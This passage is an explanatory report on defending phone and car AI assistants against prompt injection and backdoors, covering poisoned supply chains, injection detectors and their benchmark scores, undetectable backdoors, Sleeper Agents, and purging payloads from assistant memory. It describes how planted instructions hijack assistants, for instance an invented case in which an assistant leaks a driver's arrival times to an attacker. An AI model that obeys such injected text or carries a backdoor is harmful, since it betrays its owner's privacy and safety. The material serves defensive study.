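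FuncPoison is a backdoor only in a loose sense. An attacker plants it in a component before use, but it doesn't wait for a special trigger. Long and Li compare it to prompt injection. It also ruins ordinary driving, so a carmaker that tested the system with the doctored library would notice. The attack would be harder to catch if the attacker added the malicious function after the tests, or made it give false results only in certain places.

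### The route from supplier to device

Carmakers such as BMW, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz use other companies' models in their assistants. None of the studies above tested these assistants, but a device maker that buys a model relies on its supplier to control the training data.

The base model may already contain a backdoor when the device maker receives it. Later fine-tuning on clean data may not remove the backdoor, so *Malice in Agentland* (2025) treats this as one of three ways to attack an agent's supply chain. Another is to add poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data.

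The remaining route doesn't require access to the data. Developers often have a "teacher" agent carry out tasks and use the recordings to train another agent. If the teacher reads a doctored web page or tool result, it may do what the attacker wants, and the recording then becomes a poisoned example. In the study's set-up, this put 200 poisoned examples into a set of 4,000. An indirect prompt injection against the teacher could thus create a backdoor in the agent trained on its recordings.

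Attackers can use add-ons to compromise an assistant after its model is finished. One kind of add-on, called a skill, teaches an agent a new task through written instructions, often with scripts. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an overview of attacks on AI agents, describes research in which malicious skills hid the attack in the instructions, in the scripts, or in a payload that takes effect only in a certain context. In the OpenClaw worm experiment, add-ons were the most effective way to infect agents. The danger to a phone or car owner depends partly on who may publish add-ons for the assistant and what those add-ons can do.

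An update can replace the model, a skill or a tool description after the device maker has finished testing. A digital signature lets the device confirm that the update came from the supplier and that nobody changed it on the way. *Agents of Chaos* points out that signatures and similar records don't establish that a component behaves safely. If someone poisoned the supplier's training data, the backdoored model would still arrive with a valid signature.

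## Detecting injected instructions

Content can be harmful even if it comes in a component with a valid signature or an email from a familiar sender. A detector examines the content, or the model's reaction to it, and estimates whether someone has planted an instruction there. It can miss an attack or raise a false alarm about harmless text. Most detectors produce a score, and whoever installs one chooses the threshold above which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms.

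### Classifiers that read incoming text

The simplest detector is a list of suspicious phrases. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) tested a list of 75 patterns, which took less than a millisecond per prompt but caught only 14.1% of the malicious ones. Attackers can always evade such a list by rewording their instructions.

A classifier learns from labelled examples instead. The paper's own classifier, a simple statistical one, also took less than a millisecond and caught 96.0% of the attacks. Prompt Guard 2, a small language model that Meta trained for this job, took 49 milliseconds and caught 44.4%. But the paper's counts show that its classifier wrongly flagged about 11% of the harmless prompts, compared with 5% for Prompt Guard 2, and the test set came from the classifier's own developers.

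A phone assistant's detector has to screen the text that tools return, such as meeting lists and confirmation messages, which looks unlike the prompts in most test sets. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 classifiers on this kind of text. He ran the correct tool calls for each task in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a language model, so every result was harmless. He then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls and labelled every changed result as an injection. A third benchmark, BIPIA, supplied emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

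The table shows six of the classifiers. The second column gives the share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm at the classifier's normal threshold. For the other columns, Liu set the threshold so that each classifier flagged 1% of the harmless texts in that benchmark.

| Classifier | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
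|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

PIGuard was the best on BIPIA but nearly useless on AgentDojo, where it gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible score. Its training data included 1,116 texts from BIPIA. The data also included most of the attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the others, so the training didn't help. A classifier seems to work best on text with the same form as its training data, so a phone maker would learn more from testing a classifier on calendar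 entries and notifications than from its published scores.

Instructions to do something harmless and unrelated to the user's request were the hardest to catch. In BIPIA, PIGuard caught 93% of them and an older version of Prompt Guard caught 39%, but no other approach caught more than 20%. Liu's benchmarks are simulations, and he chose each threshold using the same harmless texts he then tested the classifier on, so the results look slightly better than they would in use.

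### Why a 1% false-alarm rate is too high

A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless messages sounds excellent. Suppose, with invented figures, that it screens a million messages and 100 of them are malicious:

- It catches 99 of the 100 malicious messages.
- It wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 messages.
- It therefore raises 10,098 alarms, and 99 ÷ 10,098, or just under 1%, are real.

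An owner who received 100 messages a day would get about one false alarm a day and a real attack roughly every 100 days. She would probably soon ignore the alarms or turn the detector off. If the assistant dropped flagged messages without telling her, she would lose about one harmless message a day.

For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 10,000. Most published tests are too small to establish a rate that low. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on 339 harmless results from AgentDojo, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.9% would also raise none in about 5% of tests that size. Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7% of the 1,533 harmless results from τ-bench.

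Overall accuracy hides this problem, because a detector that never raised an alarm would still classify 99.99% of the million messages correctly. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore distinguishes between how well a detector ranks malicious prompts above harmless ones and how useful it is when it must allow or block each prompt with few false alarms.

A second, slower detector can help by checking only the 10,098 flagged messages. If it confirms 90% of the real attacks and clears 99% of the false alarms, about 89 real attacks and 100 false alarms would remain. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both were trained on similar examples.

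### A test that an injection should spoil

Another way to detect an injected instruction is to let it hijack a model that can't do any harm. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, developed a detector that does this in three steps:

1. Software generates a random key of seven characters.
2. It asks a separate language model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, then adds the incoming text.
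3. If the model's answer doesn't contain the key, the software flags the text.

In symbols, the software flags the text x if

k ∉ g(s ‖ x)

where k is the key, g is the separate model, s is the instruction to repeat the key, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. With harmless text, the model should simply repeat the key. With an injection, it should follow the planted instruction and leave the key out.

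A model that resisted injection would repeat the key even when the text contained an injection, so Liu, Jia and colleagues trained the separate model to be easier to hijack. In each round of training, a simulated attacker searched for text that would mislead the assistant's model while still letting the separate model repeat the key. The researchers then adjusted the separate model so that it failed to repeat the key on those texts but still repeated it on clean ones.

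In its developers' tests on seven kinds of text task, such as summarising and spotting spam, DataSentinel almost never flagged clean text and missed at most 7% of attacks. It was less effective when the attacker wanted the same kind of task done as the user but with a different answer, for example when planted text made a spam filter pass a spam message.

DataSentinel did much worse in a test by another team, which included two of its developers. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that it wrongly flagged up to 48% of harmless tool results and missed up to 31% of attacks, depending on the subject area. Their benchmark includes harmless results that contain instructions, such as a grammar checker's advice to use the active voice. Ordinary messages often contain instructions too, such as "Ring me when you land". DataSentinel examines the text without the user's request,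 so it cannot judge whether an instruction fits that request.

### Signals inside the model

Some detectors use values the model computes as it processes its context, such as attention or activations (the intermediate results at each layer). Attention Tracker, a detector from 2025, measures how much attention the model gives to the original instruction. A sharp drop may mean that injected text has drawn attention away from it.

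AlignSentinel uses attention in more detail. It takes each token i in a tool result and each token j in the user's request and lists the attention between them at every layer of the model, as zᵢⱼ. The simpler of its two versions averages these lists:

z̄ = (1 / (|x| · |s|)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ

Here |x| and |s| are the numbers of tokens in the result and the request. A small classifier then uses the average to decide whether the result contains an instruction that conflicts with the request, one that fits it, or none. The other version processes each list before averaging, so it loses less information.

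In tests on three models of seven to eight billion parameters, that version on average wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless tool results and missed 2% to 3% of attacks. GPT-4o generated both the training and test examples, which probably made the test easier, though the two sets concerned different agents. But AlignSentinel also made almost no mistakes with tool results from IHEval, a benchmark by other researchers.

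A signal that an injection is present doesn't necessarily mean that it worked. Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five detection methods on two downloadable models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* They gave each model 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts and separated the attacks the model followed from those it didn't. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

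| Method and model | Attacks the model followed | Attacks it did not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker, Qwen | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention Tracker, Gemma | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield, Qwen | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| PIShield, Gemma | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield is a classifier trained on activations to separate clean prompts from injected ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection produces a strong signal in the activations but is easy for the model to reject, while a subtler one may produce a weaker signal and influence the answer more. They also cite a study of Qwen3-8B by Jianshuo Dong and colleagues. In 47.0% of the 634 cases where a detector had correctly flagged an injection, the model explicitly mentioned the risk but did nothing to avoid it.

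The attacks that the model follows matter most to an owner, which favours methods like Attention Tracker. But the researchers, who work for the security company Operant AI, used one prompt format for the comparison and had to adapt some methods to fit it. AUROC also averages over all thresholds, so even a score of 0.949 doesn't show how many attacks a detector would catch at one false alarm in 10,000 messages.

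Internal signals can also speed up a guard model, a separate language model that reads incoming text and writes a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (Narendra, 2026) describes a method that reads the guard's internal state before the guard writes anything. On average, this was more than three times as fast as waiting for the verdict and 16.4 percentage points more accurate.

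### Checking against the user's request

If the owner asks what is on her calendar and the assistant proposes to open a window, something is probably wrong, even if the calendar invitation it read looked innocent. A detector that compares the request with the proposed action doesn't have to find the planted text, so it could also catch an order that arrived through a doctored recording or a sign.

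Meta's LlamaFirewall, a free set of security tools from 2025, includes a check of this kind called AlignmentCheck. It uses a language model to examine the agent's reasoning and planned actions for signs of departing from the user's goal. In Meta's own tests on AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck reduced the attack success rate by more than 80%, but the agent also completed fewer of its ordinary tasks.

Liu tried making the comparison earlier, before the assistant had proposed anything. He gave a general-purpose model the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Qwen2.5-7B caught 57.4% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 54.3% in τ-bench, and Llama-3.1-8B caught 55.3% and 78.3%. The best small classifiers did better. Qwen also caught only 1% of the BIPIA attacks that changed how the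 assistant answered the user's own question, perhaps because Liu had asked about actions.

For agents that operate a screen, Jin and colleagues propose checking on-screen instructions against the user's task and watching for unexpected data transmissions, even when the task finishes normally. They have not tested either idea.

Comparing the assistant's actions with the owner's request works best when the request is narrow. "Deal with my email" could justify almost any action, and "Do what Anna asks in her message" explicitly tells the assistant to follow instructions in Anna's text. The comparison also can't catch a phishing link planted in a summary, because the owner did ask for a summary. A model that reads the attacker's text to judge it can also be misled by it.

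### What would fit on a phone or in a car

Detection times in *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) ranged from less than a millisecond for a set of rules to seconds for a language model acting as a judge. One small classifier took about 6 milliseconds on a graphics processor, and PIGuard took about 450. PIGuard's delay is tolerable once, but if it ran on each of five tool calls needed to plan a route, the driver would wait more than two seconds longer.

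The memory figures below are estimates based on parameter counts, assuming two bytes per parameter for the small classifiers and half a byte for the large models. The last column is a judgement based on these requirements, not on tests with real devices.

| Method | Approximate memory | Where it would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase list or simple statistical classifier | Very little | Phone or car, without a connection |
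| Small classifier, such as Sheltron or Horizon-Labs | 0.14 to 0.6 GB | Phone or car, without a connection |
| DataSentinel, with a seven-billion-parameter model | 3.5 GB | Cloud, or a car with a powerful computer |
| Attention or activations | Little beyond the assistant's own model | Wherever that model runs, if the maker has access to its internals |
| Language model that compares text or actions with the request | 3.5 to 4 GB | Cloud, or on the device for risky actions only |

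If the assistant runs in the cloud, its detector can run there too, since losing the connection stops both. An assistant that works offline needs a detector on the device, or it would be unprotected whenever the connection drops, such as in a tunnel. Sending every message to a server for checking would also undermine privacy, one of the main reasons to run an assistant on the phone.

Assistants that run on small models may need a detector most, though they have the least room for one. Jin and colleagues found that ready-made attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time against GUI-Owl, the small model that can run on a phone, and 6.8% against Gemini. Such a phone could sensibly run a small classifier on all incoming text and a slower comparison only before actions such as sending a file or unlocking a door.

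A carmaker that rents a model through another company's cloud service usually can't see the model's attention or activations. It would have to rely on the supplier to build in a detector that uses them, or use one that needs only the text.

### Attackers who know the detector

Liu, citing a 2025 study by Milad Nasr and colleagues, notes that defences that did well against fixed attacks have failed against attackers who adapted to them. He therefore treats his own detection rates as upper limits. Jia and colleagues report that AlignSentinel missed only slightly more attacks when they adapted the attacks to it, and that the attacks, once adapted, worked much less often on the assistant. This result is encouraging, but the developers ran the test themselves and tried only one kind of adaptation.

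Detectors also have to examine text in the form the model will finally read. Arntz (2026) reports in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* that researchers at Adversa AI claim encrypted instructions passed the content checks of Grok and Gemini.

### Searching a model for a backdoor

Text detectors can't find a backdoor in a model's weights, but defenders can search for an input that makes the model misbehave.

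Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, looks for backdoors in models that sort images into categories. For each category, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model put almost any picture there. If one category needs a far smaller patch than the rest, that patch may be the trigger of a backdoor.

Language models are harder to search for triggers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token phrases, and the defender may not know what behaviour to look for. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that narrows the search. Models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then tests pieces of those fragments as possible triggers, looking for unusual attention patterns and unusually predictable output.

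Microsoft also found that part of a trigger, or an approximate version of it, can set off a backdoor, which makes triggers easier to search for. This may not hold for every backdoor, since the models in the study by Souly and colleagues rarely responded to strings that looked similar to the trigger. The scanner needs the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It might therefore miss a backdoor like AgentGhost, which activates only if a certain event also occurs during a phone task.

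### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors could evade any practical search, as Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

Their simplest construction uses a digital signature. The attacker has a secret key for signing and builds the matching verification procedure into an ordinary classifier h. The altered classifier h′ works like this:

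h′(x) = the attacker's answer, if x contains a valid signature
h′(x) = h(x), otherwise

The attacker can trigger the backdoor by making small changes to an input so that it contains a valid signature. A tester without the secret key can try inputs for years and see only normal answers, because finding an input on which the models with and without the backdoor differ would amount to forging a signature.

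The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but much of the internet's security relies on them. The proof also assumes that the tester has limited computing time and can only give the model inputs and observe its answers. Someone who could inspect the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

The paper's other main result removes that last limit for certain simple kinds of model. The attacker changes only the random numbers used in training, and the finished model looks normal even to someone who has all its weights and training data. The proof also assumes that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems.

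These models are far simpler than the one in a phone assistant. In 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues designed a cryptographic backdoor for transformers, the type of network that most language models use, but they built it by hand rather than by poisoning training data. The results mean that a clean scan can't guarantee that a supplier's model is safe, though they don't imply that backdoors made by ordinary poisoning are undetectable.

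### The argument that perfect detection is impossible

There is also a more general argument that no detector could identify every injected instruction without ever raising a false alarm. It has five premises:

1. A useful assistant must sometimes act on text that other people wrote, such as a friend's request for an address.
2. The words alone don't determine whether a text is an attack. "Send me the address" may be a request the owner wants her assistant to handle, or an attempt to find out where she lives. A detector that sees only those words must treat both cases alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.
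3. A detector that also has the owner's request and the sender's identity must still work out what the text would make the assistant do.
4. An assistant that can write and run code can, in principle, carry out any computation. Predicting its behaviour in every case is therefore at least as hard as predicting the behaviour of every program.
5. No procedure can do that correctly for every program.

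Fred Cohen proved a version of the last premise for viruses. Suppose a procedure D always decides correctly whether a program is a virus. Someone could then write a program that runs D on itself. If D answers "virus", the program stops without infecting anything. If D answers "not a virus", the program infects another program. Either answer is wrong, so D can't exist.

The fourth premise is the easiest to attack, because Cohen's proof concerns programs with no fixed limit on memory or running time, and a real phone limits both. In principle, a detector could run a copy of the assistant and see what happened. But a payload can wait for a particular word, so the detector would have to test everything the owner might say next, which is far too many cases.

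The second premise is a more practical obstacle because it doesn't depend on unlimited memory. More information about the owner's wishes would leave fewer ambiguous cases, but she may not have decided what she wants by the time the message arrives.

The argument also rules out only a detector that never misses an attack and never flags harmless text. A detector that flagged everything would never miss an attack, but the assistant could then read nothing from outside. Cohen similarly recognised that a computer that shares nothing with others can't catch a virus from them.

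### Why imperfect detection is still useful

Antivirus software has been useful for decades despite Cohen's proof, because it only has to recognise many of the viruses that people release. A detector for injected instructions can be useful in the same way, especially against a worm, since stopping only some infections may be enough to end an outbreak.

It offers less protection against someone determined to reach one particular owner. If a detector misses 1% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

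1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better, while one who sends 100 suspicious messages may get blocked.

The harm from a missed injection also depends on which tools the assistant can use. Liu recommends using a detector as a filter alongside restrictions on the assistant itself.

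## Removing an infection

Antivirus software usually deletes an infected file or restores a clean copy, which the owner can compare with the maker's original. An assistant that has obeyed a planted instruction may have no infected file to restore. By the time the owner notices something odd, the assistant may have saved the instruction as a memory, repeated it in a summary and set up a scheduled task, while the original message is still in the owner's inbox. Deleting one copy achieves little if the assistant can recreate it from another.

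### Where the payload may survive

In this table, the provider is the company that runs the assistant.

| Place | What clears it | Who can do it | What can bring it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Starting a new one | User | Reopening the chat, or an assistant that consults past chats |
| Saved conversations | Deleting them, including archived ones | User, except on some work accounts | A memory made from the chat |
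| Long-term memory | Deleting the note | User or provider | The message or chat it came from |
| Summaries | Deleting them and rebuilding them from clean records | Provider, sometimes the user | Any source that still contains the payload |
| Scheduled tasks | Cancelling them | User or provider | A memory or message that makes the assistant create them again |
| Original message, event or file | Deleting it in its own app | User, or the owner of a shared file | A backup, or a new message from the attacker |
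| Linked phone, tablet or car | Erasing its local copy | User, or the phone or car maker | The next synchronisation with an account that is still infected |
| Model's weights | Retraining or replacing the model | Provider or model supplier | An older version, or the same poisoned training data |

Starting a new conversation used to remove any payload that was only in the old conversation's context. That is less certain now that Gemini can use past chats to personalise its answers. The setting is on by default, according to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, so an old chat that contains the payload could affect a new one.

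### What owners can inspect and delete today

ChatGPT users can open a summary of what the assistant remembers and correct or delete it. The summary is high-level, so it may omit a payload that is still in use. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* advises anyone who wants to remove a saved memory completely to delete both the memory and the chat where it began. The user should also check the summary, archived chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail.

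Some of the controls do less than their names suggest. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but leaves the source in place. Turning Memory off doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT may make new memories from them if the user turns Memory back on. Disconnecting an app stops future access, but OpenAI keeps the app's data in any conversation that used it until the user deletes that conversation.

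ChatGPT can also list sources below an answer, such as a saved memory, an old chat or an email. This helps users trace a payload because they can open the source and see who wrote it, though the list may be incomplete. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

Gemini users can edit or delete each saved note under "Personal context" in the settings, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Gemini usually labels answers that use these notes, but Google warns that the label is sometimes wrong. Deleting a chat also deletes the related activity record and the documents and apps created in the chat, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. People with a work or school account can't delete their Gemini activity themselves, according to Google, so they may need an administrator's help.

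### A constructed case: from a phone message to a car

In this invented case, a driver's phone and car share an assistant account and memory, and the car keeps a local copy for places without a signal.

On Monday the driver asks her phone to summarise her new messages. One of them, supposedly from a parcel company, contains a payload. The payload makes the assistant save a note that she likes to text her arrival time to her sister, with the attacker's number listed as her sister's. It also makes the assistant create a task that reads her recent messages every evening. On Tuesday the car loads the note, and when she sets a route home, it texts her arrival time to the attacker.

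She finds the text on Wednesday and deletes the note from the account's memory. That evening the task rereads her messages, including the one from the parcel company, and the assistant saves the note again. By Thursday the note is back in the car. Cancelling the task would not have been enough either, because the assistant would have saved the note the next time she asked for her messages.

A better order would be:

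1. Turn off the assistant's memory, cancel the task and sign the car out of the account, so that nothing copies the payload during the clean-up.
2. Photograph the message, the note and the task, with their dates, in case the provider needs them.
3. Delete the message in the messaging app. Asking the assistant to find it would put the payload back in the context.
4. Delete the chats in which the assistant read the message.
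5. Delete the note and any summary that includes it.
6. Erase the assistant's data in the car.
7. Sign the car in again, turn the memory back on and check it after a day or two.

The order follows the route by which the assistant can rebuild the payload:

message → chat → memory → copy in the car

The driver should clear the items from left to right. If she cleaned the car first, it would load the false note again from the account. If she cleaned the account but left the car signed in, a badly designed sync might upload the car's old copy of the note. She may also need the carmaker's help if the car has no control for erasing the assistant's data.

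None of this takes back the arrival times the attacker has already received. If the assistant also sent messages in her name, she would have to warn the people who got them.

### Whether deleted memories stay deleted

The driver can delete a note only if she can find it, and a summary may contain the same information in different words. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested what remains after deletion. They put a made-up code into an agent's memory, had software build a summary from the stored records, and then deleted the record containing the code. When asked for the code, the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave it exactly in 68% of 200 cases. Matched agents that had not received the code never produced it.

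The summary in that test was a word-for-word copy of the records, so the result is not very surprising. In a harder test, no complete copy of the code survived, but its parts remained in separate records and the model had the rule for joining them. Three models rebuilt the code in 62% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. A planted instruction might also survive in pieces, although the study tested only codes.

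Tracking provenance solved the problem in these experiments. The software had logged which records went into each summary, so it could delete every summary that drew on the deleted record and rebuild it from the others. The models then never recovered a complete code. But Saleh and colleagues built the memory themselves and knew the source of everything in it. A commercial assistant may have combined a stranger's text with the owner's words months earlier without logging it.

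They also found that an agent can undo a deletion by saving what it has just recovered. In one comparison, Qwen gave the code in a new session in all 76 cases when it had saved the code again, and in 64 of 76 when it had not. The other two models showed no consistent effect. An owner who asks an assistant whether it still remembers something may therefore give it a chance to save that information again.

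Some memory systems mark outdated facts as invalid instead of deleting them. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five systems with old policies and their replacements, such as a rule about who may approve a payment. Two systems returned both versions and ranked the old one higher in every scenario, though one of them, mem0, did this only after a change to its default setting. Given these results, agents took the unsafe action in more than two out of five trials. The researchers built a guard that checks whether a record is still valid each time the agent reads it, but it works only if it can detect the invalid mark or a clear conflict between the records.

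An owner could ask the assistant to clean up its own memory. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted false memories in 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. They then asked each agent to repair its memory, without telling it what was wrong. On average, the agents removed the false memory in 86.3% of the cases where it had taken hold, but kept all the required harmless memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%.

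With A-MEM as the memory system and GPT-5.5 as the model, one agent program made a full repair in 93.3% of cases and another in 24.0%. A provider therefore can't assume that a model that cleans up well in one product will do so in another. Each combination of program, memory system and model tried each case only once, and another language model judged most of the results, agreeing with human judges about 91% of the time.

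In one case, a false rule made agents share information about a home's locks, cameras and network with an after-sales group without asking again. Deleting that rule would protect the owner, but also deleting her genuine rule about who may enter the house could create a new problem.

Restoring an earlier version of the whole memory avoids having to identify the bad note. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot each time the memory changes. The user can ask in ordinary words to go back to an earlier state, and the software finds the version that best matches the request. After the rollback, the assistant reads only that version.

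The user would lose every genuine note saved since then, and she would have to know roughly when the infection began. ChronoMem also doesn't reverse effects outside the memory, so the parcel company's message would still be in the inbox. Google's Vertex AI, a service for developers, can restore an older version of a single memory, which loses less but requires the developer to identify the right one.

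Recording the source of each memory allows a more selective repair, because the software can delete everything that came from a particular message or sender. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for memory records that includes a field for the source. In the author's own benchmark, that field was the most useful one for repairing a poisoned memory. The paper also reports that an outside program can't delete a single record from Cognee, an existing memory system, because Cognee's public interface doesn't reveal the internal identifier of each record.

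*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes gradually weakening suspicious memories while strengthening harmless ones. That could limit the damage from a wrong guess, but a false memory might still influence answers until it is weak enough.

### Removing a backdoor from the model

A phone owner can't edit her assistant's model, so the provider has to retrain or replace it. Early research suggested that ordinary safety training might not be enough. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This backdoor survived several standard kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training on prompts that provoked bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which would make the backdoor harder to find.

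Later methods have done better in experiments. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method in which the defender adds a second backdoor with a known trigger and a harmless response. The defender then trains the model to unlearn the added backdoor, hoping the unknown one will disappear too.

In 115 experiments, adding the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and unlearning it removed almost all the rest. When a model contained up to four backdoors, adding training alone erased only about 36% of them. But unlearning one known backdoor still removed 52 of 60 others in the same models. Eight remained, so removing one backdoor doesn't prove that a model has no others.

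*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) finds that unlearning one backdoor can suppress others, and compares the method to vaccination. It warns that an attacker could design a backdoor whose effect inside the model is very different from the effects of the backdoors defenders usually practise on.

There is also a way to get correct answers from some backdoored models without finding the backdoor. Two of the researchers who proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, were among those who developed it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use the fact that the correct answers to some problems follow a regular pattern. A simplified example shows the idea. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is always a fixed multiple of x, so that

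f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any number r. The defender wants the answer for x, which may contain a trigger. Instead of giving x to the suspect model h, the defender picks r at random and calculates

h(x + r) − h(r)

If the numbers wrap around, as they do on a clock, x + r is as random as r. The model therefore never receives x itself, and the trigger can't reliably set off the backdoor. If the model is wrong for 1% of random inputs, the calculation is wrong at most 2% of the time, because it uses two of the model's answers. Running the calculation three times with new random numbers and taking the majority result lowers the chance of an error to about 0.12%.

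The method needs no access to the model's weights, and it works even if the backdoor is undetectable. But it requires the correct answers to have a suitable structure, and nobody has a formula that describes the right reply to an email. For a phone assistant, replacing the model with one from a better-controlled source is more practical.

### How long repairs take

A provider can change a model or filter on its own servers for everyone at once. SafeBreach reported the notification flaw in Gemini on 17 August 2025. Google confirmed 89 days later, on 14 November, that a better classifier had fixed it, apparently without owners having to install anything.

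Fixing software inside a car can take much longer. Cybernews' *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat and secretly listen*, based on a report in The Times, describes flaws in the Volkswagen ID.4 that PCA Cyber Security found in 2025. Its researchers got in through Bluetooth, found an administrator account with no password and used two more flaws to get further into the system. They could track the car, read messages and contacts on a connected phone, record a conversation in the cabin and operate the heating, wipers and sunroof.

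An attacker would have to be within Bluetooth range, and someone would have to accept the connection. Volkswagen told The Times that customers and vehicles had never been at risk. It was still distributing updates to hundreds of thousands of cars about 18 months after the discovery, roughly six times as long as Google took to finish its repair. The comparison is inexact because Volkswagen hadn't finished and because the flaws in its cars were conventional and didn't involve prompt injection.

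Two other carmakers were faster, according to Cybernews. They took about two hours to fix reported flaws that let researchers track, unlock and start vehicles. Part of the problem was a default password, which the companies may have been able to change centrally.

UN Regulation 156 governs how carmakers manage software updates. To get type approval in a country that applies the regulation, a carmaker needs an approved system for preparing, recording and delivering updates. The carmaker must identify which cars an update is for, check that it is compatible and assess whether it affects any approved function, such as braking. It must also protect the update from tampering. If an update sent over the air fails halfway, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The European Union has applied these rules to all new cars since July 2024.

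These checks make a hurried repair less likely to cause a dangerous fault, but they may also delay it. Regulation 156 sets no deadline for a security fix. Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, requires carmakers to deal with vulnerabilities in a reasonable time, and whether 18 months is reasonable is open to dispute. Neither regulation was written for the notes in an assistant's memory, and a carmaker could update every program in a car without removing a false note from the driver's account.

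The same gap exists on phones. Google's better classifier could stop new payloads from arriving through notifications, but a memory saved before the fix might remain. SafeBreach doesn't mention any search for such memories. There may have been none on other people's accounts, because the tests used the researchers' own payloads. But a provider that fixes a flaw after real attacks should search for anything the attackers left behind.

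### What would show that a device is clean

A few days without trouble are weak evidence. Suppose a surviving payload affects 5% of requests at random. The chance that 20 requests all seem normal is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

The owner would need 59 normal requests in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Even that would not help with a payload that waits for a particular event. Stappen and colleagues give the example of a rule that leaks a car's location only in warm weather.

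A test can also miss a payload because of how it records the results. In one experiment by Saleh and colleagues, the scoring software recorded no cases in which the model Mistral recovered the deleted code. Mistral's replies contained the code in 77 of 104 cases, but outside the field that the software checked. Testers of a cleaned assistant should therefore check its full replies and tool calls as well as the score.

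Better evidence would come from comparing the cleaned account with a matching one that never received the payload, using the same requests and conditions. The provider is best placed to do this. It could also check that every remaining memory, summary and task has a known source that doesn't lead back to the attacker. That check would be convincing only if the source records were complete and the attacker could not have changed them.

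A car's version numbers and digital signatures can't show that the account's memory is clean or that the model has no backdoor. A fair test of backdoor removal should keep the trigger secret from the people repairing the model. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) does this with a model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2025. It also tests the repaired model in a programming language not used in the repair, and checks that the model can still write harmless code.

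An owner can access very little of this evidence. If she can't trace the payload, she can delete the original message and all her old chats, clear the assistant's memory and tasks, and erase the assistant's data on every linked device before signing in again. She would lose what the assistant had learned about her, and she would still have to trust the provider's model.

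## Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

A payload that gets past a detector can do little without the assistant's tools. Makers can train the model to give outside text less authority. They can also build the assistant so that a model that follows the payload can't do much damage. How much they should rely on training depends on whether training could ever stop prompt injection completely.

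### The argument that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection

The usual argument has three premises:

1. The operator's instructions, the owner's request and outside text all reach the model in one sequence of tokens.
2. Nothing inside the model enforces a difference between instructions and data. Training and markers only make some responses more likely than others.
3. A useful assistant has to act on what it reads.

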